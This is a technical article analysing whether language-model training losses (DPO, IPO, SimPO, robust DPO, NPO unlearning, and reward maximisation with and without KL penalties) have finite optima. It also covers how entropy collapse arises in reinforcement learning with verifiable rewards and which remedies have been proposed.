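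In the second experiment, one response never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove its probability to 0 at every β, while under IPO the probability fell gradually as β was reduced. They expect this case to be much more common in real data, because when there are many possible responses and the dataset is small, most responses appear once or twice and may never win. They argue that a policy should stay close to the reference model when there is so little evidence about a response.

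The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result. It has one vote for a over b and one for b over a, but none involving c. Neither loss therefore has any gradient on c's logit, and the uniform policy already minimises both. The dataset is probably a misprint. Adding a vote for b over c would produce the behaviour the paper describes, with a and b tied and c's probability falling to 0 under DPO.

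When a response loses every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that response's probability shrinks relative to the winner's. The loss does not depend on a response that nobody compared, but the probability of that response can still change. For example, suppose responses a, b and c start out equally likely, and the only vote is for a over b. Gradient descent then raises a's logit and lowers b's by the same amount t, leaving c's logit unchanged. At t = 5, the probability of c has dropped from 33% to 0.7%, only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

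### Optimal policies that avoid the training data

Fisch and colleagues extend the analysis from one pair to a whole dataset by assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Training can then lower each term of the average loss independently, and each term approaches 0 only as its margin goes to infinity. Their Proposition 1 states that, for every positive β, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are infinitely higher at every global minimiser than under the reference model. As before, these "global minimisers" lie on the boundary, which finite logits cannot reach.

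Corollary 1 shows that, if the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, these are exactly the policies that give probability 0 to every rejected response and positive probability to every preferred one. All the remaining probability can go to responses that are not in the data.

Even far from the boundary, policies with the same loss can give the preferred response very different probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a log-probability of −20, and β is 0.1. One policy raises the preferred response by 15 nats and lowers the rejected one by 35. Another lowers the preferred response by 50 nats and the rejected one by 100. In both cases the two changes differ by 50 nats, so the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.0067. The first policy produces the preferred response 0.7% of the time, up from two in a billion under the reference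 model. The second produces it with probability 4 × 10⁻³¹ and the rejected response even less often, so it almost never produces either.

Fisch and colleagues see this as an unusual kind of overfitting. An overfitted model normally repeats its training examples too often, but this one may almost never produce the good responses it was trained on. They add that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have only one or a few annotations per pair and the policies have billions of parameters.

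### What carries over to shared parameters

Part of the argument holds for any architecture, including language models, which do not have a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss of a pair is positive at every finite margin. If a model can bring the average loss arbitrarily close to 0, the infimum is 0 and no finite parameter setting reaches it. The two assumptions only guarantee that all the margins can grow without bound at the same time.

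For a model with shared parameters, that has to be checked. The simplest case is a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed vector of features and θ holds the trainable weights. The normalising constant is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels, so the margin is

m = β(θ − θ_ref) · (φ(w) − φ(l))

This is again logistic regression on feature differences. The linear program for reward models therefore applies unchanged, and its result depends on neither β nor the reference model.

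A real language model normalises its probabilities at every token. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts and different normalising constants, so the constants no longer cancel. Scaling up the last layer can therefore narrow the margins on some training pairs while widening others. In a reward model with a linear last layer, the same scaling widens every reward gap, so ranking every training pair correctly proves that the loss has no finite optimum. For a language model, positive margins on every training pair are strong evidence that no finite optimum exists, but not proof.

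Corollary 1 does not carry over to policies with shared parameters. With separate parameters, the leftover probability can go to any unseen response, but shared parameters tie unseen responses to the ones in the data, so training that widens the recorded gaps also determines which unseen responses gain probability. Fisch and colleagues study a bag-of-words policy, in which each token has one logit and token order doesn't matter. They prove that gradient descent on one pair moves probability from the preferred response to strings that repeat a single token, the one whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one.

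For example, take a vocabulary of five words in which "clear and short answer" is preferred to "clear and long answer". The two responses differ in one word, so gradient descent raises the logit of "short" and lowers that of "long" by the same amount t. At t = 5, the probability of the preferred response has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.0000003, and the policy generates "short short short short" 92% of the time. Meanwhile, the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown by 10 nats, which lowers the loss.

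In this example, the probability of the preferred response rises to 0.0022 at t = 0.63 before it collapses. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an upper bound on the probability. The bound never rises, but it starts far above the actual value. A fall in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement. The loss permits it here but doesn't require it, because lowering only the logit of "long" would also send the loss to 0 and would leave the preferred response with a probability of 0.0039, higher than at the start.

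### The growing-margin test

Most pairwise losses depend on a single number, the margin or something like it. One can test such a loss with a pencil or a few lines of code:

1. Write the loss of one pair as a function f(m) of the number that training tries to increase, and check that m can grow without limit.
2. Calculate f at m = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
3. See whether f falls towards a floor, falls without limit, goes flat or turns up.
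4. If the data contain several votes per pair, repeat this with p·f(m) + (1 − p)·f(−m), where p is the share of votes for the preferred response.

For a pair with unanimous votes, a loss that keeps falling as m grows has no finite optimum, whether it approaches a lower bound or falls without limit. A loss that falls and then stays flat has a range of finite optima, and one that falls and then starts to rise has a finite optimum at the turning point. These are the only possibilities for a convex loss, whose slope never decreases as m grows.

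Tang and colleagues sort losses in much the same way. They treat preference training as binary classification, so any classification loss yields a training method. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC the hinge loss and IPO a squared loss. The exponential loss, exp(−m), keeps falling as m grows, as DPO's does.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SimPO as dropping the reference model and using the log-probability of a response divided by its length. For SimPO, m is β times the difference between these averages for the chosen and rejected responses, and the loss is log(1 + exp(γ − m)), where γ is a constant called the target margin. An average log-probability cannot rise above 0 but can fall forever, so m has no upper limit, and beyond a certain point it can grow only if the rejected response becomes less likely. Despite the name "target margin",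 the loss keeps falling after m passes γ, because γ only shifts the DPO curve to the right.

| Loss | f(m) | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 | As m grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.31 | 0.000045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Falls towards 0 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | log(1 + exp(1 − m)) | 0.69 | 0.00012 | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | Falls towards 0 |
| SLiC hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flat from m = 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flat from m = 1 |
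| IPO squared | (m − ½)² | 0.25 | 90 | 9,900 | Turns up at m = ½ |

Tang and colleagues set the constant in the squared loss to 1, while others use ½. This is equivalent to rescaling β.

The test also shows that some modified losses still have no finite optimum. The f-DPO family replaces the KL divergence in DPO with another divergence, which changes the logarithm in the margin to a different function. With the forward KL divergence, for instance, the margin becomes β(π_ref(l)/π(l) − π_ref(w)/π(w)). *Explicit Preference Optimization* shows that in every valid member of the family this function goes to minus infinity as its argument goes to 0. The margin can therefore still grow without limit if the rejected response's probability goes to 0 while the preferred response's probability stays fixed. Constrained Preference Optimization, proposed by Yang and colleagues, subtracts a fixed amount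 from the margin of each pair. Like γ in SimPO, this shifts the loss curve without making the loss rise at large margins.

When there are votes on both sides, the losses that have finite optima differ in how much the best margin reflects the size of the majority. If 80% of the votes are for A, the best margin is 1.39 for DPO, 1 for the hinge loss and 0.3 for the squared loss. If 60% are for A, the best margins are 0.41, 1 and 0.1. The hinge loss therefore gives the same margin for a narrow majority as for a large one.

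Passing the test shows only that the optimal margin is finite. IPO passes, but like DPO it does not determine the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimal policy is unique if the responses in the data come from a distribution that covers everything the reference model can produce, but real datasets do not meet this condition.

A finite optimum also does not guarantee better outputs from a run of ordinary length. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses for 20,000 steps, over a range of β, and judged them with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The peaks were similar in height across losses and came at similar KL divergences. The losses differed mainly in their best β, which was about 1 for the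 two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others.

Those 2024 models are several generations old, but more recent results from Yang and colleagues show the same pattern. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, DPO won 28.9% of comparisons, SimPO 30.0% and Constrained Preference Optimization 32.6%, although all three losses keep falling forever on one-sided labels. The growing-margin test predicts only where a loss would lead if training continued.

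### Robust DPO has no lower bound

Robust DPO, a correction for wrong labels, turns the floor of the DPO loss into a bottomless slope. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has been reversed with a known probability ε, below one half. If L(w, l) is the DPO loss with w as the preferred response, their loss is

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

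Averaged over random reversals, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, and that is the reason for the design. Because log(1 + exp(m)) = m + log(1 + exp(−m)), the formula simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−m)) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

This is the ordinary DPO loss minus a straight line in the margin m. At ε = 0.1 the line has a slope of 0.125, so the loss is −1.25 at m = 10, −12.5 at m = 100 and −125 at m = 1,000. It becomes negative at about m = 1.5, whereas the DPO loss is always positive.

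Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the weight on each pair's gradient equals the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). The DPO weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, but the added term is constant. At ε = 0.4 it equals 2, four times the initial DPO weight, whether the margin is 0 or 1,000. They describe the updates as more aggressive than DPO's, in the right direction for correct labels and in the wrong direction for reversed ones.

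The loss on a pair has a finite optimum only when the share of contrary votes exceeds ε. With 20% contrary votes and ε = 0.1, the optimum is at a margin of 1.95, compared with 1.39 for DPO. When the share equals ε, the loss falls towards a lower bound that it never reaches, as DPO's does with unanimous votes. When the share is below ε, the loss has no lower bound. This is always the case for a pair with a single label, and ten votes are often too few to prevent it. If everyone truly prefers A and 10% of the labels are reversed at random, ten votes contain no reversal 35% of the time.

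The paper's theory does not reveal the problem because it assumes bounded parameters and network outputs. A continuous loss on a closed, bounded set always has a minimum, but for a single one-sided pair that minimum is at the largest margin the bounds allow. The error guarantee also depends on the bounds, through a factor that is 57 if the largest allowed margin is 4 and about 22,000 if it is 10. The guarantee for ordinary DPO, which the paper obtains by setting ε to 0, contains the same factor.

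Robust DPO performed well in short runs. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes over the data, robust DPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for SLiC and 0.82 for IPO. The two losses with finite optima did not score higher as a group. But a 1,000-step run gives little evidence of what the constant push does later, and a sentiment score can stay high while the text gets worse in other ways.

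*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents robust DPO and suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation noise. Over that range the constant push is between 0.06 and 0.33. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead handles noise by estimating a weight for each comparison, and it leaves most weights at exactly 1. On those pairs the loss is ordinary DPO, which is bounded below but has no finite optimum when the labels are one-sided. Conservative DPO adds the reversed loss, which robust DPO subtracts, and this change of sign is enough to make the loss rise at large margins.

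Chowdhury and colleagues suggest applying the same correction to SLiC and IPO, and the growing-margin test gives opposite results for the two. SLiC's hinge loss has finite optima, but beyond m = 1 the corrected version equals −ε(1 + m)/(1 − 2ε), which has no lower bound. IPO's corrected squared loss is m² − m/(1 − 2ε) + ¼, which still rises at large m. Its minimum moves from m = ½ to m = 1/(2 − 4ε), or 0.625 at ε = 0.1. A developer who wants this noise correction can therefore use it safely with a squared loss.

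### Finite optima in the wrong place

A loss can also have an optimum that is wrong, which is a different fault and needs different remedies. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies policies that cannot express the true reward. In its example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy's only parameter raises A's logit whenever it lowers B's. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises A at the expense of the better response B, and the average reward drops below that of the reference model, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. Yang and colleagues describe what looks like a related fault. They state that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback are equivalent only if the reference model does not favour the rejected response too strongly, a condition that failed for 45.5%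 of pairs in a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. To prove that the condition is necessary, they start from the reinforcement-learning solution and lower the DPO loss further by widening the gap on a pair with a one-sided label. That step works at any finite policy, whether or not the condition holds, so the proof relies on the loss having no finite optimum and does not establish a separate fault. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities and each response has its own logit, the two methods have the same optimum even where the condition fails. The 45.5% failure rate does show that this shared optimum often still ranks the rejected response first, because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that already did.

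## Checking likelihood and reinforcement-learning objectives

Objectives that don't use comparisons can also lack a finite optimum. You can check for this by finding the distribution over responses that optimizes the objective and seeing whether that distribution gives any response probability 0.

### Fine-tuning on one answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the training answer y for a prompt. The loss is 0.69 when this probability is 0.5, 0.01 when it is 0.99, and 0 only when it is 1. If every prompt has one answer and the model is flexible enough to fit them all, the average loss can get arbitrarily close to 0. A softmax model would need infinite logits to reach 0, so there is no finite optimum.

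Adding more answers per prompt doesn't give fine-tuning a finite optimum. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, writes the average cross-entropy as H(q) + KL(q‖π), where q is the distribution of answers in the data and H(q) is its entropy. Only the second term depends on the model's policy π, and it is zero only when π = q. If the data contain two answers equally often, the infimum is log 2, or about 0.69, and the policy that attains it gives each answer probability 0.5 and every other string probability 0. Fine-tuning differs from DPO, which has a finite optimum when votes on a pair conflict, because the cross-entropy also falls whenever an unseen response loses probability.

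Unlike DPO, cross-entropy determines the limit that the policy approaches, because the probability of the training answer has to rise towards 1. Ordinary training runs also stop far from that limit. At an average loss of 0.01 nats per token, a 400-token answer has a probability of only 1.8%. Raising that to 99% would require a loss of 0.000025 nats per token.

### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy gives gradient ascent, the unlearning method whose loss has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* proposes a replacement, NPO, that treats the unwanted text as the rejected response in a comparison and drops the preferred response from the DPO loss:

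NPO loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β)

The loss is always positive, so it has a lower bound of 0. But with m = −β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the loss equals (2/β) log(1 + exp(−m)), which is the DPO curve multiplied by a constant. It therefore fails the growing-margin test as DPO does, and the text's probability still tends to 0.

NPO changes the speed. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight

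W = 2π(y)^β / (π(y)^β + π_ref(y)^β)

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, the weight is 0.24 once the log-probability has fallen by 20 nats and 0.013 after a fall of 50. As β goes to 0, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

The paper proves a rate for logistic regression when there are at least as many parameters as examples to forget and the examples barely overlap. The distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and with the logarithm of that number under NPO. For example, suppose each full-strength step lowers the text's log-probability by 1 nat. With β = 0.1, the log-probability then falls by roughly these amounts:

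| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 nats | 29 nats |
| 1,000 | 1,000 nats | 53 nats |
| 10,000 | 10,000 nats | 76 nats |

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model now many generations old, and TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The aim was to make the model forget some of the authors, so that it matched a model retrained without them. When forgetting 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth step and then got much worse. The best stopping time varied between tasks without a visible pattern. When forgetting 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed the benchmark's statistical test of forgetting (p-value above 0.05) while largely preserving the model's general abilities. With more weight on the remaining authors, the same combination also passed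 when forgetting 50% and 90%.

The paper suggests that some divergence may be unavoidable, since unlearning tries to undo earlier optimisation. I think that concedes too much, because the target is the retrained model, which has finite logits. But neither loss depends on where that target is, so a run can pass close to it and keep going.

Later work mostly describes NPO's advantage in terms of the bound. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound with making unlearning more stable, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) credits the weight with preventing unbounded optimisation. The second claim is too strong if it refers to the logits, which still diverge under NPO, though only logarithmically. The stability comes from the shrinking weight rather than the bound, because a loss with a lower bound can still move at a nearly constant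 speed for a very long time.

### Maximising expected reward

Reinforcement learning without a penalty maximises the policy's average reward, the sum of π(y)r(y) over all responses. If one response has the highest reward, any probability on another response lowers the average, so the best policy is deterministic and the logits diverge.

The speed can be calculated for two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, where q is the probability of B. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the slope of the average reward with respect to a response's logit as the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward).

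1. The average reward is 1 − q, so A has an advantage of q and B an advantage of −(1 − q).
2. The slopes are (1 − q)q for A's logit and −q(1 − q) for B's, so the gap between the logits grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q).
3. When the logit gap grows by a small amount, q falls by q(1 − q) times that amount. So dq/dt = −2q²(1 − q)², where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.
4. Once q is small, dq/dt is close to −2q², which means that 1/q grows by about 2 per unit of time. So q falls like 1/(2t).

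Starting from q = 0.5, the exact solution gives 6.4% at t = 10, 0.53% at t = 100 and 0.050% at t = 1,000. The logit gap is 7.6 at t = 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in t adds about 2.3 to it.

Mei and colleagues prove that this rate is general. With K possible actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform start and a learning rate of 0.4, the average reward after t steps is at most 5K²/t below the best possible. They also prove that the same method can't converge faster than 1/t, apart from constant factors. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is uninformative until t exceeds 50 billion, so the theorem is useful for describing the shape of the curve but not for predicting a run's length. They also show that adding an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability, makes convergence exponentially fast, but the policy then converges to a different target with finite logits.

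Cross-entropy training on A also makes q eventually fall like 1/(2t), but it is much faster early on if A starts out unlikely. Its logit gap grows at a rate of 2q, without the factor 1 − q. If A starts with a probability of 0.1%, the gap at first grows at a rate of about 2 under cross-entropy and 0.002 under expected reward, because a policy that almost never produces A almost never earns the reward for it. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, describes problems on which the slow start under expected reward lasts exponentially long or longer.

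### Several equally good answers

If several responses share the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal, and the loss doesn't say how to divide the probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training nevertheless ends with a single winner. For responses i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they derive

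d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Two right answers have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger update and the ratio of their probabilities grows. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. With right-or-wrong rewards, their equation gives much slower growth, because the advantage of a right answer equals the total probability of the wrong answers, which goes to zero.

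Suppose two right answers start at 50% and 30% and a wrong one at 20%. The more likely right answer then has 62.5% of the total probability on right answers. That share has risen only to 73% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 2.7%, and it reaches 99% when the wrong answer is down to about 7 in a million. So following the exact gradient does concentrate probability on one right answer, but only long after accuracy has almost stopped improving.

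Sampled training can collapse much more sharply than this. Sinha and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a policy on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, and the policy ended up almost entirely in one of them, even with an entropy bonus. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Their remedy divides an outcome's reward by its share of the group, so that the ideal policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This cut the distance from that ideal about ninefold on the two-dimensional grid, but only by about 30% on a four-dimensional one. When wrong answers earn 0, their ideal probability is also 0, so the remedy evens out the probabilities of the right answers without creating a finite optimum.

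### What a KL penalty guarantees

With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of answer A against answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), so finite rewards give a finite optimum. The penalty also determines the split between equally rewarded answers, which keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse. That is true only in the formal sense that the worse answer keeps a positive probability. For a reward gap of 1, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 at β = 1, by 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, where nobody will ever sample the worse answer.

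The guarantee doesn't extend to a reward model fitted to unanimous labels, because no β can offset an infinite reward gap. With an automatic checker that awards 0 or 1, the gap is at most 1, so adding a penalty always gives a finite optimum.

### Entropy collapse without the penalty

Many developers leave out the KL penalty in that setting. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a maths or coding problem and rewards it with 1 or 0. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent methods removed the penalty because it limits how much the policy can learn. Without the penalty, the optimum is again on the boundary.

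Developers track how close a policy is to the boundary by measuring its entropy, usually the average of −Σ p log p over the next-token distributions. Entropy is 0 when every distribution puts all its probability on one token. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with the penalty's weight set to 0. Entropy fell towards zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

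They found that a curve with two fitted constants described each run:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is the accuracy on held-out problems and H the entropy. When the entropy runs out, the curve stops at b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points on maths and 1.9 on code. Changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm hardly moved the curve, but changing the model or the data did. The ceiling b − a is usually well below 100%, because being certain of an answer on training problems is not the same as being right on new ones.

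The entropy falls because the rewarded answers tend to be ones the model already gives often. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy at each step is approximately minus the learning rate times a covariance, taken between a response's log-probability and the product of its probability and advantage. Rewarding a response that is already common therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. In the two-response example, entropy rises until the probability of A reaches 50% and then falls. The covariance stayed positive in their measurements because a pretrained model's more likely answers are more often correct.

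Two later results support this mechanism. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives that updates with positive advantages tend to lower entropy and updates with negative advantages tend to raise it. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) used the covariance to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints. Excluding failed runs, they were right 95.5% of the time.

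### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

The fitted curve is more contested than the mechanism. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) uses a model in which training multiplies the probability of each solution strategy by exp(success rate × training time). From this it derives a general form of the curve, b − R = a · exp(H/κ), and Cui's curve is the case κ = 1. Because κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one, the exponent may differ between models and tasks.

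Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, dispute that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for following instructions.

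This refutes the strong reading, that every gain requires a loss of entropy, but not the curve itself, which Cui and colleagues propose only for runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. They also say the curve is probably not universal, since other teams had observed different patterns.

Yu and colleagues compare entropy with accuracy across six training objectives, on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models trained with one objective, GTPO, had almost no entropy left a quarter of the way through training, yet finished with 61% and 71%, respectively, on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The best 7-billion-parameter model scored 77%. The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy at either size. Each run used one random seed, so small differences in ranking mean little, but the GTPO result is hard to explain if low entropy always ruins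 a model.

In experiments with Qwen3 models, Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with more entropy over the course of training reached higher accuracy, while entropy differences confined to the last steps had little effect. This would fit the view that entropy helps a model find good answers but is not needed once it has found them.

They also traced part of the entropy collapse to rounding. GRPO and similar methods compare each token's new probability with its old one and clip the ratio to limit each update. When software rounds the log-probabilities to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the computed ratio is too high on average. Rare tokens whose probability should rise then reach the upper limit too early, and tokens whose probability training is lowering reach the lower limit too late. After the team fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, one method's entropy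 rose in a setting where it had previously collapsed. Some published cases of entropy collapse may therefore be partly numerical artefacts. The lack of a finite optimum determines where exact training would end up, but rounding and clipping can have a larger effect over the few thousand steps that a team actually runs.

### Remedies for entropy collapse

The proposed remedies differ in whether they change the objective or only the steps taken towards it.

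| Remedy | What it does | Finite optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with a fixed reference model | Charges for leaving the reference model | Yes |
| Fixed entropy bonus | Rewards spreading probability | Yes, possibly a bad one |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | Changes the bonus to hold entropy near a target | No fixed one, since the objective keeps changing |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets rare, successful tokens gain more per update | No |
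| Clip-Cov | Skips some updates on tokens with high covariance | No |

A fixed bonus is the simplest of these but is hard to tune. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a policy that picks every token at random has an entropy of 11.5 nats per token. If the bonus is 0.1 per nat of average token entropy, random text scores 1.15, more than the reward of 1 for a correct and certain answer, so the optimum is finite but useless. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple bonus often makes entropy explode and the text incoherent, and *STARE* (2026) describes such bonuses as highly sensitive to their weight. *STARE* adds that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse. Jin and colleagues reduced overconfidence with far smaller weights of 0.001 and 0.002.

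Clipping limits how fast entropy can fall. Petrenko and colleagues show that the usual setting allows a drop of at most 20% per update, but entropy can still fall by 99% in 21 updates, so this limit alone is weak protection. Raising only the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 works better. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this prevented the collapse and even raised entropy. It works by changing the balance between rare and common tokens, but it does not give the objective an optimum.

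Cui's team proposed Clip-Cov and a variant, KL-Cov, which puts a KL penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of a training library, gives their average scores over seven maths benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

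By 2026 others had found limits to these methods. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run dropped from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that ended in a marked final answer fell from 95% to 1%. Because nearly every answer failed, the rewards within a group no longer differed and gave no signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such runs, likewise concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not prevent every kind. In one of its runs without Clip-Cov, entropy held steady but accuracy rose and fell repeatedly.

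The two methods by Petrenko and colleagues respond to changes in entropy during training. REPO lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. It doubles this correction when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. ADAPO uses the same comparison to move the upper clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.32. Both scored higher than the methods they modify, GRPO and DAPO. But plain on-policy training, which uses fresh answers for every update, had the best result on AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps. With better numerical precision and none of these corrections, it completed 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the hard ones.

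### When concentration is harmless

If the checker is right and a user wants one correct answer, a policy that always gives that answer is fine. The optimum is at infinity, but every step towards it improves the policy. Lowering the DPO loss doesn't necessarily improve the policy, because the loss can keep falling while the probability of the preferred response goes to zero.

Training also slows down by itself as the policy nears the boundary, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is correct. With groups of eight answers and a 1% error rate, 92% of groups are entirely correct.

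Yu and colleagues make the case more precise by splitting the entropy over complete answers into uncertainty about success, variety among successful answers and variety among failures. Training is meant to remove the variety among failures. Failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 of their trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 when they compared answers to the same questions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) goes further by using low entropy as the only training reward, without using any correct answers for reference. This can work only if the model's confident answers tend to be right.

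The argument weakens when people want several attempts at a problem. Researchers measure success in that case with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one strategy solves 60% of problems and another solves the other 40%, and the model starts by choosing between them with equal probability. Pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. If training moves 99% of the probability to the first strategy, pass@1 rises to 59.8% and pass@10 falls to 63.8%.

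Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must make some problem harder to solve. This assumption is strong. The trade-off would disappear if one strategy did at least as well as the others on every problem, or if each problem had its own policy. The trade-off therefore comes from sharing strategies across problems, as language models do, and the theorem alone can't show how large it is in a real model.

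The measured losses are moderate. Among Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the one with the highest single-answer accuracy on MATH500 had a pass@64 of 92.6%, while the highest pass@64 was 94.8%. The variety of correct solution strategies shrank in every trained model for which they could report it, but the evidence linking this variety to pass@64 is only exploratory. Jin and colleagues found that answers became less diverse as entropy fell. They also found a smaller difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers after training, which makes the model's confidence less informative. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with evolution strategies instead of GRPO covers a broader range of reasoning problems.

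Concentration can also make later training harder. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either maths or AppWorld and then on the other task. Averaged over three seeds, models first trained with GRPO learned the second task much less well than models that had kept their entropy. The first-stage rewards were correct, so the difficulty came from the concentration itself.

The analysis also assumes that rewards are correct. A checker that tests only the final answer gives full reward to a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number. A sound derivation gets the same reward, so if the faulty one is more common at the start, training favours it under the rule for equally rewarded answers.

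## Working out how fast and in which direction a run drifts

The distance a DPO run drifts in a given number of steps depends on its speed, and its endpoint depends on both speed and direction. A short equation gives the speed for a single preference pair.

### One pair

Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that the path becomes a smooth curve. Let Δ be the log-ratio gap, so the margin is m = βΔ. Let η be the step size, t the number of steps, and g the length of the gradient of Δ. The larger g is, the more a small change in the parameters can change Δ.

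1. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), so the gradient of the loss is −βσ(−m) times the gradient of Δ.
2. A step against that gradient moves the parameters by ηβσ(−m) times the gradient of Δ, which raises Δ by ηβg²σ(−m).
3. Multiplying by β gives the change in the margin, dm/dt = c/(1 + exp(m)), with c = β²ηg².
4. If η and g² stay fixed, integrating from m = 0 gives

m + exp(m) = ct + 1

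At first the margin grows linearly with the amount of training t, at a rate of c/2. Later the exponential dominates and the margin is close to log(ct).

| ct | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
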